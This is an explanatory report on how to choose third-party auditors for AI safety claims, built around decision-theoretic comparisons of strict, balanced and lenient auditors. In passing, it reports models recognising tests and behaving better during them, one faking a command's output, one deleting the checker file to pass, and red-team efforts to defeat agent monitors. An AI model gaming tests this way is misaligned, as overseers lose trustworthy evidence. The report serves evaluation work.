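# Choosing Third-Party Auditors for AI Safety Claims

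## What third-party safety audits are and who chooses the auditor

In a third-party safety audit, an outside organisation checks whether a company is right to call the AI system it built safe. The practice is only a few years old. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to the launch of its GPT-4 model in 2023. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were bringing outside reviewers into their offices. These reviewers mostly call themselves evaluators or assessors, but this report uses "auditor" for any outside organisation that tests or reviews a safety claim and reports a verdict.

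A safety claim is a developer's statement, specific enough to be true or false, that a model, safeguard or practice keeps a risk acceptably low. "We take safety seriously" is not a safety claim because no test could show it to be wrong. An example from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, comes closer, but "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" doesn't specify whom the model might assist or how much help is meaningful. OpenAI used a more precise version for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, asking specialists how far a model could move a motivated novice towards competent work. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that doesn't refuse any requests.

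Other claims concern safeguards. A developer might state that its filters stop users from getting working attack code out of a model, even when they disguise the request, and a tester can try to get past those filters. Claims can also cover what happens inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who run them, is assessing four claims at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developer's controls during internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces all four.

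Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* why a developer's own testing is not enough for outsiders, even though its staff know the system better than anyone. A developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with its model, and members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts. The developer also decides whether its own precautions are sufficient while racing rivals to release its models, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Readers of the published results can rarely tell under what conditions the tests were run, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

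Publishing everything would help with that last problem, but some details could help an attacker and others are trade secrets. So the developer shows its evidence to an outsider, who publishes a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for letting reviewers in. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. Those cases are some evidence that outside testing can help, but they don't show how often the testers' verdicts are right.

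### Producing facts and judging evidence

Auditing covers both testing a model to produce new facts and judging evidence that the developer supplies.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version of it, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering) and answers to a questionnaire about key claims. METR then generated new results by running the model on its own suite of software tasks.

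A month earlier, METR had judged the case made in one section of an Anthropic risk report about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. It objects in particular to the weight Anthropic placed on a survey about use of the model, which gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Such a reviewer depends on what it gets to see. For a review in October 2025, METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key Anthropic employees.

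Testing and reviewing require different skills. A tester has to build good tasks, get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model and notice when the software has gone wrong. A reviewer needs practice in finding flaws in arguments. The Frontier Model Forum describes faults to look for, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or resting a conclusion on assumptions that nobody has checked. Someone who reviews only the design of a test will miss errors made in running it, while someone who runs an excellent test may never ask whether the developer's case for safety depends on it.

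Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, goes further and doubts that one organisation should do both. He expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter to a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest, so whoever weighs the whole case will be several steps removed from any single test. That person will gain little from being in the same organisation as, say, the people who try to break into the company's network. He finds it odd that well-known papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine the two roles.

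At least one organization has done both jobs. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR tested the models and assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Shlegeris is probably still right about the skills, so anyone hiring an auditor should ask which of the two jobs its track record comes from.

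Sometimes the cost of experiments determines who runs them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to test how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the training procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it had rejected and why.

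### Who does the work

Few organisations can do either job. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman puts the number at a few dozen worldwide. He runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification of AI companies.

Specialist research groups, most of them non-profits, do much of the visible work. METR, the most prominent, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its work in the year to November includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, tests of two models before release, and two three-week attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Apollo Research has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce, another non-profit, has six weeks there to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether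 models behave as their developers intend. SecureBio specialises in biological risk. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, audited Google DeepMind in 2026.

Commercial firms with far more money are entering the field. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Security companies test how much models can help hackers, and one of them, Irregular, assessed GPT-5. None of the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI named in autumn 2026 is an accounting firm, although Accenture began as the consulting arm of one.

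Some of this commercial work may not be auditing. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate term, supplementation, for outside help that extends a developer's capacity without really testing the developer's claims.

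Governments also have testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which have both tested models before release. An international network of such institutes has published three joint exercises, in which the members' roles were very unequal. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

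Not everyone accepts the specialist groups as neutral. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that US officials long distrusted them over their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters favour slower AI development. David Sacks, President Trump's former lead adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Part of the difficulty is that the field is small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

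### How a verdict can turn out

An auditor's verdict either supports a safety claim or rejects it, and the claim is either true or false. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The verdict supports the claim** | Correct | False assurance |
| **The verdict rejects the claim** | False alarm | Correct |

False assurance is a verdict that supports a false safety claim. For example, an auditor might agree that a model cannot help with a biological weapon when it can. A false alarm is a verdict that rejects a true safety claim, which may lead the developer to hold back a harmless model or add unnecessary restrictions. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, so it counts both kinds of error equally.

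Accuracy alone can mislead. If most of the claims developers submit are true, an auditor who approved every one would be highly accurate but would miss every dangerous model. Two auditors can also be equally accurate even if one's errors are mostly false assurances and the other's are mostly false alarms.

Actual verdicts don't always fit the table neatly. METR said the argument in Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, but a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to either treat such a finding as a rejection or set it aside. If they treat it as a rejection and the claim was true, the effect is the same as a false alarm, even if every criticism was fair. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software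 around it.

Even careful testers can reach the wrong conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that test results are informative outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them, which would make auditors too confident that the models are safe.

### The developer and the regulator

Two kinds of party might appoint an auditor, and they want different things from it.

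A developer has good reason to want an accurate audit, because a hidden fault can become an expensive incident. Brundage and colleagues list several benefits of a rigorous audit for the developer: early warning of problems, the trust of business customers and government agencies, evidence to show a court, and an advantage in bidding for contracts. Early warning requires the auditor to be right, but a favourable verdict can bring the other benefits even if it is mistaken, at least until something goes wrong. A false alarm makes the developer lose sales and time to its rivals.

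A regulator is accountable for harm to people who had no say in the release and no share in the profits, so false assurance should matter more to it than to the developer. It can't ignore false alarms, because delay also harms the people who would have used the model, but it doesn't lose revenue when they happen. A regulator and a developer could therefore agree on how often each auditor errs, and in which direction, and still have good reasons to choose different ones.

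Developers now nearly always choose their own auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary White House accord, and they will presumably choose their own too. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, while METR was to use its own money, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline. AVERI took no compensation for the DeepMind audit, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

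The developer decides what the auditor sees and for how long, regardless of who pays. NPR found that SecureBio got four business days to test an OpenAI model called Astra before its release, though the two had agreed on five. A voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

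The newer arrangements give auditors more access, but the developer still largely sets the terms. Reuters reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. SecureBio has a lower tier of access at Anthropic, for narrow investigations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and critics say the company's November programme falls well short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for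 such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the model. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had authority only over the design were at most partially independent. Those projects were mostly far from the leading AI companies, so the finding applies to auditors such as METR and Apollo only by analogy, but the analogy is close. These auditors may choose their own methods, but they cannot test a model that the developer does not give them access to.

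Government testers are in a similar position. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the scheme is voluntary, so the agencies see only the models of developers that opt in.

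## Working out what an imperfect audit is worth to a decision

Decision value is a better guide to choosing an auditor than accuracy, because one false assurance can do far more damage than one false alarm. An audit's decision value is how much it lowers the expected loss of the decision it informs, not counting the audit's own cost. Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

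In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out how to calculate what more evidence is worth to a business before it makes a decision. For example, a manufacturer can inspect a sample of parts before accepting the whole batch. The decision analyst Ronald Howard named the subject "information value theory" in 1966. An audit is like the manufacturer's sample in that it costs money, can mislead, and is worth having only if it might change what the buyer does next.

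### Setting up the decision

The value of an audit depends on the decision it serves, so that decision has to be specified first. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the same advice to people who build safety tests. Its example is an official deciding whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year, one jurisdiction, and attackers who already work at the sites. The test can therefore leave out nuclear plants if the jurisdiction has none. It can also skip the system's ability to research a target from outside, because an insider already knows the target. It should focus on whether the system helps someone move between computers on the network.

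A simpler example is enough to compare auditors. Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards stop novices from getting serious help with biological weapons. The decision-maker, who could be the developer or a regulator, can release the model now or delay it. Releasing it causes a loss of 100 if the claim is false, and delaying it causes a loss of 10 if the claim is true.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
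|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0 | 100 |
| **Delay** | 10 | 0 |

Raiffa and Schlaifer measure each loss against the best action the decision-maker could have taken knowing the truth. A zero therefore means that no other action would have been better, even if something bad still happens. Measuring losses this way makes them easier to estimate, because the developer only has to forecast how much a delay would reduce the model's earnings, rather than the total earnings.

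Both losses need a common unit, but it doesn't have to be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the director of a clinic who is choosing between an old drug and a new one and counts patients cured. If the new drug has unpleasant side effects, the director can ask how much higher its cure rate would have to be to make up for them. A regulator could ask how many needless delays would be as bad as one release of a dangerous model, and in this example the answer is ten.

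The decision-maker also needs a prior, the probability before the audit that the claim is false. Here it is 20%.

Without an audit, the decision depends on q, the probability that the claim is false. Releasing has an expected loss of 100q, and delaying has an expected loss of 10(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 1/11, or about 9.09%, and delaying is better above this action threshold. At the prior of 20%, the expected loss is 20 for releasing and 8 for delaying, so the decision-maker should delay.

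A perfect auditor would remove all of that loss, so no audit of this claim can be worth more than 8. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend working out this ceiling early. The calculation requires no knowledge of the auditor, and it rules out any audit that costs more than the ceiling.

### From verdicts to a decision value

Auditor A is balanced. It supports 10% of the false claims it sees (its false-assurance rate) and rejects 10% of the true ones (its false-alarm rate).

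Of 1,000 claims like the developer's, 200 would be false and 800 true. Auditor A would support 20 of the false claims and 720 of the true ones, so the probability that a supported claim is false is 20 out of 740, or 2.7%. It would reject 180 false claims and 80 true ones, so the probability that a rejected claim is false is 180 out of 260, or 69.2%. This calculation is Bayes' rule, which turns the prior and the auditor's error rates into a new probability for each verdict.

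The decision-maker should release after a supporting verdict, which puts the probability below the action threshold, and delay after a rejection, which puts it far above. Over the 1,000 claims, this leads to 20 releases on false claims, for a loss of 2,000, and 80 delays on true ones, for a loss of 800. The expected loss is 2.8 per claim, compared with 8 without the audit, so A has a decision value of 5.2 per claim.

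In general:

Decision value = (lowest expected loss without the audit) − (expected loss if the decision-maker takes the best action after each verdict)

For two actions and two verdicts, and a decision-maker who follows the auditor, this becomes:

V = min[pR, (1 − p)D] − [pfR + (1 − p)gD]

Here p is the prior, R is the loss from releasing on a false claim, and D is the loss from delaying on a true one. The auditor's false-assurance rate is f and its false-alarm rate is g. The first bracket contains the expected losses from always releasing and always delaying, and the second is the sum of the losses from false assurances and false alarms. If V is negative, the decision-maker does better by ignoring the auditor, so the audit's decision value is zero.

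An audit's decision value can't be negative for a buyer who can ignore the verdict. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give the corresponding theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better when the evidence might change the decision. Real audits aren't free, so the buyer has to subtract their cost from the decision value. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the remainder the expected net gain.

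Two competitors could also do the audit. Auditor B is strict, with a false-assurance rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Auditor C is lenient, with rates of 40% and 1%.

| | A (balanced) | B (strict) | C (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-assurance rate | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| Probability the claim is false after a supporting verdict | 2.70% | 0.66% | 9.17% |
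| Probability the claim is false after a rejection | 69.2% | 49.5% | 93.8% |
| Expected loss with the audit | 2.8 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Decision value | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0 |

C is the most accurate auditor and is worth nothing. B is the least accurate and is worth the most.

### Why the most accurate auditor is worthless

Of the 1,000 claims, C supports 80 false ones and 792 true ones, so a claim that C supports has a 9.17% probability (80 out of 872) of being false. That is less than half the prior, so C's verdict is informative, but the probability is still just above the action threshold of 9.09%. The decision-maker should therefore delay whether C supports or rejects the claim. Since C's verdict never changes the decision, it is not worth paying for. Releasing whenever C supports a claim would give an expected loss of 8.08, slightly worse than delaying without an audit.

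C narrowly fails. If its false-assurance rate were 35%, it would be worth 0.92, still far less than A or B, even though it would be more accurate than either.

Accuracy is misleading here because it counts every wrong verdict equally. In this example there are four true claims for every false one, so an extra percentage point on the false-alarm rate produces four times as many wrong verdicts as an extra point on the false-assurance rate. But each false assurance causes ten times the loss of a false alarm, so an extra point on the false-assurance rate adds 0.20 to the expected loss, while an extra point on the false-alarm rate adds only 0.08.

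The same arithmetic shows why B is better than A, even though B makes 104 more mistakes over 1,000 claims. Switching from A to B prevents 16 false assurances, which saves 1,600, and adds 120 false alarms, which cost 1,200. The net saving is 400, or 0.4 per claim.

B's lead over A is small enough that their fees matter. If one unit of loss is a million dollars, B is worth $400,000 more than A, so a buyer should prefer A if B's fee is more than $400,000 higher.

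Delaying without an audit is slightly better than following C, and hiring A or B is much better. But developers may rarely delay by default, and C would help one who would otherwise release the model without any audit. Because C catches 60% of false claims, following it would cut that developer's expected loss from 20 to 8.08.

### When one auditor is better for every decision

A decision-maker with different losses might rank these auditors differently. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision. When auditors can only support or reject a claim that is either true or false, one auditor is at least as good as another for every decision only if it meets two conditions. Its support must leave the probability that the claim is false at least as low as the other's support does, and its rejection must leave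 that probability at least as high as the other's rejection does.

By this test, none of the three auditors is better than another for every decision. A claim that B supports has only a 0.66% chance of being false, the lowest of the three, but a claim that B rejects is about as likely to be true as false. A claim that C rejects has a 93.8% chance of being false, the highest of the three, but C's support is the least reassuring. A falls between them on both counts. An auditor with both error rates at 5% would be better than A for every decision, but not better than B or C for every decision.

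An auditor can have a lower error rate of one kind than another auditor and still be no better for any decision. Suppose someone tosses a coin each time A rejects a claim, and changes the verdict to support if it lands heads. The altered reports have a false-alarm rate of 5%, half of A's, but their false-assurance rate is 55%. They can't be better than A's reports for any decision, because anyone who has the originals could toss the coin themselves. In the running example, the altered reports have a decision value of zero, compared with 5.2 for the originals.

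Statisticians call this garbling, which means adding noise to a result in a way that doesn't depend on the truth. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the full theorem, which says that source A has at least as low an expected loss as source B for every decision and every prior exactly when B has the same error rates as a garbled version of A. The coin toss shows why garbling can never help. The converse, that a source which is never better than its rival must be equivalent to a garbled version of it, is harder to prove.

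Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that for a question with two possible answers, the comparison can be made entirely in terms of the two kinds of error. This gives another way to check the three auditors. Overturning A's rejections at random until its false-alarm rate fell to C's 1% would raise its false-assurance rate to 91%, compared with 40% for C. Overturning A's supporting verdicts in the same way until its false-assurance rate fell to B's 2% would raise its false-alarm rate to 82%, compared with 25% for B. So neither B nor C is a degraded version of A, because each keeps one error rate low while making fewer errors of the other kind than A would at that rate.

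Sometimes one option does dominate, and people can choose it without arguing about losses. In an example from the 1951 paper, a researcher knows how common two characteristics are and wants to find out whether they are independent or linked to a particular degree. The researcher can sample from one of four groups, the people with or without each characteristic. Sampling from the rarest group is at least as informative as sampling from any other, whatever decision depends on the answer. An auditor comparing two designs for the same test may occasionally find that one dominates in this way.

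The theorem also gives a reason to ask for more than a pass or a fail. Reducing a detailed report to one word garbles it, so the word can't be worth more than the report. Suppose C could sort the claims it supports into clean and doubtful cases, and the clean group contained 396 of the 792 true claims but only 20 of the 80 false ones. A clean case would then have a 4.8% probability of being false, low enough to justify release. C's decision value would rise from zero to 1.96 without any new testing. Gekker and colleagues similarly ask test designers for "high signal density", for example by recording how many steps of an attack a model completes. A pass/fail test gives the same zero to a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through an attack and one that fails immediately, though the first could greatly help a human attacker.

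Dominance is harder to find when there are more than two possibilities. Blackwell gives an example with three, in which one experiment is better than certain others for every decision, but the ranking no longer holds after an arbitrarily small change to the others' probabilities. Real safety claims can be false in many ways, some much worse than others, so a buyer will usually have to compare audits for a particular decision.

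### Conditions for a verdict to change the decision

An auditor can have very low error rates and still be worthless to the person who hires it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove this for a company that evaluates an AI agent already in use. If the company can't repair the agent, or has set its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no value however large the sample. A finding also has no value if repairs are free and the company can make them all, because it would make them anyway. But when the company can fix only one of two faults, it gains by learning which is worse.

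For a release decision, this means that someone with the power to delay must be willing to use it. Acting on only some of an auditor's rejections can be worse than having no audit. If managers release the model whenever B supports the claim but also override half of B's rejections, their expected loss rises from 2.4 to 11.2, more than the 8 they would face if they simply delayed. The audit loses all its value once they override about 32% of rejections. A developer can reduce this risk by stating in advance what it will do after each verdict.

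The decision-maker should also settle in advance what counts as a bad result. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the danger threshold while they are designing the test, because disputes are much more damaging once the results are in. In their infrastructure example, the threshold might be a system that can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. Without such a figure, a developer that wants to release a model can always argue that its score isn't high enough to matter.

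A verdict is worth less if it arrives after the release, because the developer can prevent only the harm that hasn't yet happened and can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss avoided this problem by commenting before its release. A slow verdict also loses value when the default is to delay. If B takes half the delay period to report, its support can prevent at most half the loss from delay, and its decision value falls from 5.6 to 2.6. But a rushed test, like SecureBio's of OpenAI's Astra, will probably miss more.

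Audit results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviewed job applicants between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability shifted even between the updates the company had logged. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they had observed from any update. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden shifts, and it concerns one company's interviewer, not a safety claim. Still, the buyer of a safety audit also has to ask how long the result will last. In Zhang and Esposito's simplified model, an agent that drifts four times as fast needs evaluating about twice as often.

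Even a prompt verdict that everyone obeys is of little use if the audit tests for the wrong things. Suppose B's tests cover only half of the ways the claim could be false. If the claim is false in one of the other ways, B supports it as often as it supports a true claim, 75% of the time. B's false-assurance rate then rises from 2% to 38.5%, and its decision value drops to zero. B has to cover more than about 62% of the probability that the claim is false to have any value.

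Gekker and colleagues describe several ways such gaps arise. For safety reasons, developers often test hacking ability without an internet connection, but real attackers can look things up, so a dangerous model can seem harmless. Other flaws make a model look more capable than it is. In one hacking exercise, a model wrote out a command along with the file contents it expected to see, including the secret text it was supposed to find, without opening the file. It had evidently seen the exercise in training. Another model earned a nearly perfect score on a debugging task by deleting the file that the test compared its answer against. Some hacking competitions that developers use as safety tests include puzzles that have little to do with security, such as finding a path through a maze. An auditor's published error rates are informative only if its past tests resembled the claim now in question.

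An audit may also change how much people investigate afterwards. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse advice that arrives before someone decides how much more evidence to gather. They write about AI advice, but the mathematics applies to advice from any source. When there are only two possibilities, as in the running example, using the advice well can't make the final decision worse on average, even if people then investigate less, but with three possibilities it can.

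In their example, a doctor's patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a severe one that it helps a lot, or one for which treatment is harmful. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have improved the decision, which saves the cost of the test but may leave the patient worse off. A regulator could make a similar mistake if a favourable audit led it to cancel the one check that would have found a rarer and more serious fault. So decision-makers should compare the whole investigation with and without the audit, including any checks that a favourable verdict would lead them to skip.

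### If the prior and the losses are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability that a safety claim is false, or how many delays are as bad as one disaster. The figures of 20%, 100 and 10 are invented, and a decision-maker who wanted a particular auditor could choose figures that favor that auditor.

Raiffa and Schlaifer faced the same objection and replied that anyone who picks a rule for acting on evidence has to judge how much each kind of error matters, whether or not they put numbers on it. They complained that statisticians treated the figures .05 and .95 with the "superstitious awe" usually reserved for the number 13. A regulator that required auditors to be at least 90% accurate would be treating that figure in much the same way. In the running example, the rule would admit A and C and exclude B, the best of the three.

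People who rely on unaided judgement may also neglect the numbers they claim to use. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four language models a choice between inspecting safety evidence and deploying a system immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. If an undetected problem always leads to failure, inspection is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. Inspecting deducted up to 60 points, so the probability should often have determined whether to inspect. Yet raising it from 10% to 70% changed the models' inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points, even though they nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value. Managers might do better than these models, but a written calculation would show whether they had.

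The strongest reply to the objection is that the ranking often stays the same even when the guesses are far off. Multiplying both losses by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so only their ratio matters. The next table keeps the prior at 20% and the loss from a needless delay at 10, and varies only the loss from releasing on a false claim.

| Loss from releasing on a false claim | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best choice |
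|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 | C |
| 50 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 | A |
| 100 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0 | B |
| 500 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | B |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

B is the best choice when the loss from a mistaken release is between 75 and 1,500, so two officials could estimate that loss at 100 and 1,000 and still hire the same auditor. A is best between 12 and 75, and C is best only when a mistaken release is about as bad as a needless delay. Above 1,500, even B's support isn't reassuring enough, and the decision-maker should delay without hiring an auditor. A lower prior moves the ranking in the same direction as a smaller loss.

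A decision-maker who can't settle on a figure therefore need only decide whether releasing on a false claim is more than 7.5 times as bad as delaying on a true one. If it is, B is better than A at this prior. If the ratio is close to 7.5, the choice matters little because the two auditors are worth nearly the same.

The ranking is much more sensitive to the auditors' error rates. B's lead over A disappears if B's false-assurance rate is 4% instead of 2%, or if its false-alarm rate is 30% instead of 25%. Telling 2% from 4% with any confidence would take hundreds of claims known to be false, far more than any AI safety auditor is likely to have judged.

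## Choosing a lenient, balanced or strict auditor, or several

Whether a lenient, balanced or strict auditor is best depends on what the decision-maker would do without an audit. In the running example, the prior is 20%, so the decision-maker would delay, and the strict auditor B is worth more than the balanced auditor A or the lenient auditor C. If nearly all of the developer's past claims had held up, the prior might be only 5%. This is below the action threshold of 9.09%, so without an audit the decision-maker would release the model, at an expected loss of 5. The ranking of the auditors then changes, even though the losses and error rates stay the same.

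| Prior | Choice without an audit | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 0.82 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 5% | Release | 3.55 | 2.53 | 2.91 |
| 20% | Delay | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0 |

When the prior probability that a claim is false is 5%, A is the best of the three auditors and C is second. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 would be false and 950 true. B would catch 49 of the false claims but also hold up about 238 true ones, while C would catch 30 false claims and hold up about 10 true ones. If the prior is below about 2.9%, C is the best of the three.

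### Why a biased adviser can be worth more

In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) showed that a rational political leader should sometimes choose an adviser with a known bias, even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no appeal of its own. If an adviser who nearly always favours new projects opposes one, something is probably wrong with it, whereas the leader learns little from that adviser's approval. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy, where mistakes have severe consequences for leaders, who therefore have most to gain from such a warning.

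The same thing happens with the auditors at a prior of 5%. If C rejects the claim, the probability that it is false rises to 76%. If B rejects it, the probability rises only to 17%. Either rejection justifies a delay, but most of the delays B causes will be needless. B's support is much more reassuring than C's, but the decision-maker was going to release the model anyway. At a prior of 2%, B's rejection leaves the probability at 7.4%, below the action threshold, so B can't change the decision.

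At a prior of 20%, the decision-maker leans towards delay and needs a good reason to release. B's support is a good enough reason, but C's isn't. In both cases the decision-maker benefits from choosing an auditor who shares its leaning, because that auditor's disagreement is the most convincing.

This advice is risky for anyone whose leaning is wrong. Suppose a developer believes the prior is 2% when it is really 20%. It will hire C and release the model whenever C supports the claim, which gives an expected loss of 8.08, compared with 2.8 if it had hired A. Calvert's argument therefore gives a confident developer a respectable reason to hire a lenient auditor, but it gives a regulator reason to accept that auditor only if the regulator shares the developer's confidence.

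The advice also depends on the kind of error the auditor makes. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) distinguishes bias by commission, where a source sometimes gives a false report, from bias by omission, where it sometimes fails to report what is true. The best source is biased in the same direction as the person consulting it if the bias is by commission, and in the opposite direction if it is by omission.

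To see why, imagine two auditors who are never wrong but sometimes return "inconclusive". The first can expose 90% of false claims and confirm 60% of true ones, and the second can expose 60% of false claims and confirm 90% of true ones. At a prior of 5%, the first is worth 4.5 and the second 4.05. At 20%, they are worth 6.0 and 7.2. A decision-maker who leans towards release most needs proof that the claim is false, and one who leans towards delay most needs proof that it is true. So a buyer should ask whether a candidate will issue a verdict or decline to give one when its evidence is weak.

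People are not good at choosing between sources with different biases. Charness and colleagues paid volunteers to pick one of two computerised sources, whose biases they could see, and then guess whether a hidden state was green or orange. As many volunteers consistently chose the source that leaned towards their existing belief as chose the better source. Those who picked the better source improved their guesses about seven times as much as those who picked the worse one. The colours were arbitrary, so the volunteers had no reason to want either answer. Many gave thoughtful but mistaken explanations for how they chose. Someone choosing an auditor when a product launch is at stake will probably do no better without working through the numbers.

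### Three meanings of bias

People who call an auditor biased may mean that its standard is strict or lenient, that nobody knows which it is, or that the auditor misreports what it finds. Calvert's argument covers only the first case, and only when the buyer knows the auditor's standard.

A buyer who knows an auditor's error rates can correct for its standard by using Bayes' rule to work out what each verdict means. B and C are both biased in this sense, but their verdicts won't mislead such a buyer. The correction can't recover information that the auditor never collected, so C is still worth nothing at a prior of 20%.

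An unknown leaning is worse because the buyer may apply the wrong correction. Suppose a buyer with a 20% prior thinks it has hired B but has hired C. When the auditor supports the claim, the buyer will think the probability that the claim is false has fallen to 0.66%, when it is really 9.17%. The buyer expects an average loss of 2.4 and gets 8.08, slightly more than it would have lost without an audit. A buyer who realises that the auditor could equally well be B or C can allow for both. The audit is then worth 2.76, about half as much as one from an auditor known to be B.

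Misreporting is a different problem, because the auditor's error rates then depend on what it wants and how it expects the buyer to react. An auditor might find a serious fault and still support the claim because it hopes for another contract. Its past error rates don't reliably predict its future ones, because it may have reported honestly when little was at stake.

Calvert doesn't treat advice as strategic in this way, but *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends his model to strategic advisers. The adviser knows whether a project is good and recommends whichever decision it prefers. The policy-maker learns most from an adviser with exactly the same predisposition, who recommends the project just when the policy-maker would want to go ahead. If the adviser is too hostile to the project, the policy-maker ignores its objections.

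Letterie and Swank also consider a policy-maker who must persuade a sceptical parliament. That policy-maker may do better with an adviser closer to parliament's view, even though the policy-maker learns less from the advice. Similarly, a developer that needs a regulator's approval may have to hire a stricter auditor than it would choose for its own information, because the regulator would discount support from a lenient one.

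### When a second adviser makes the first dishonest

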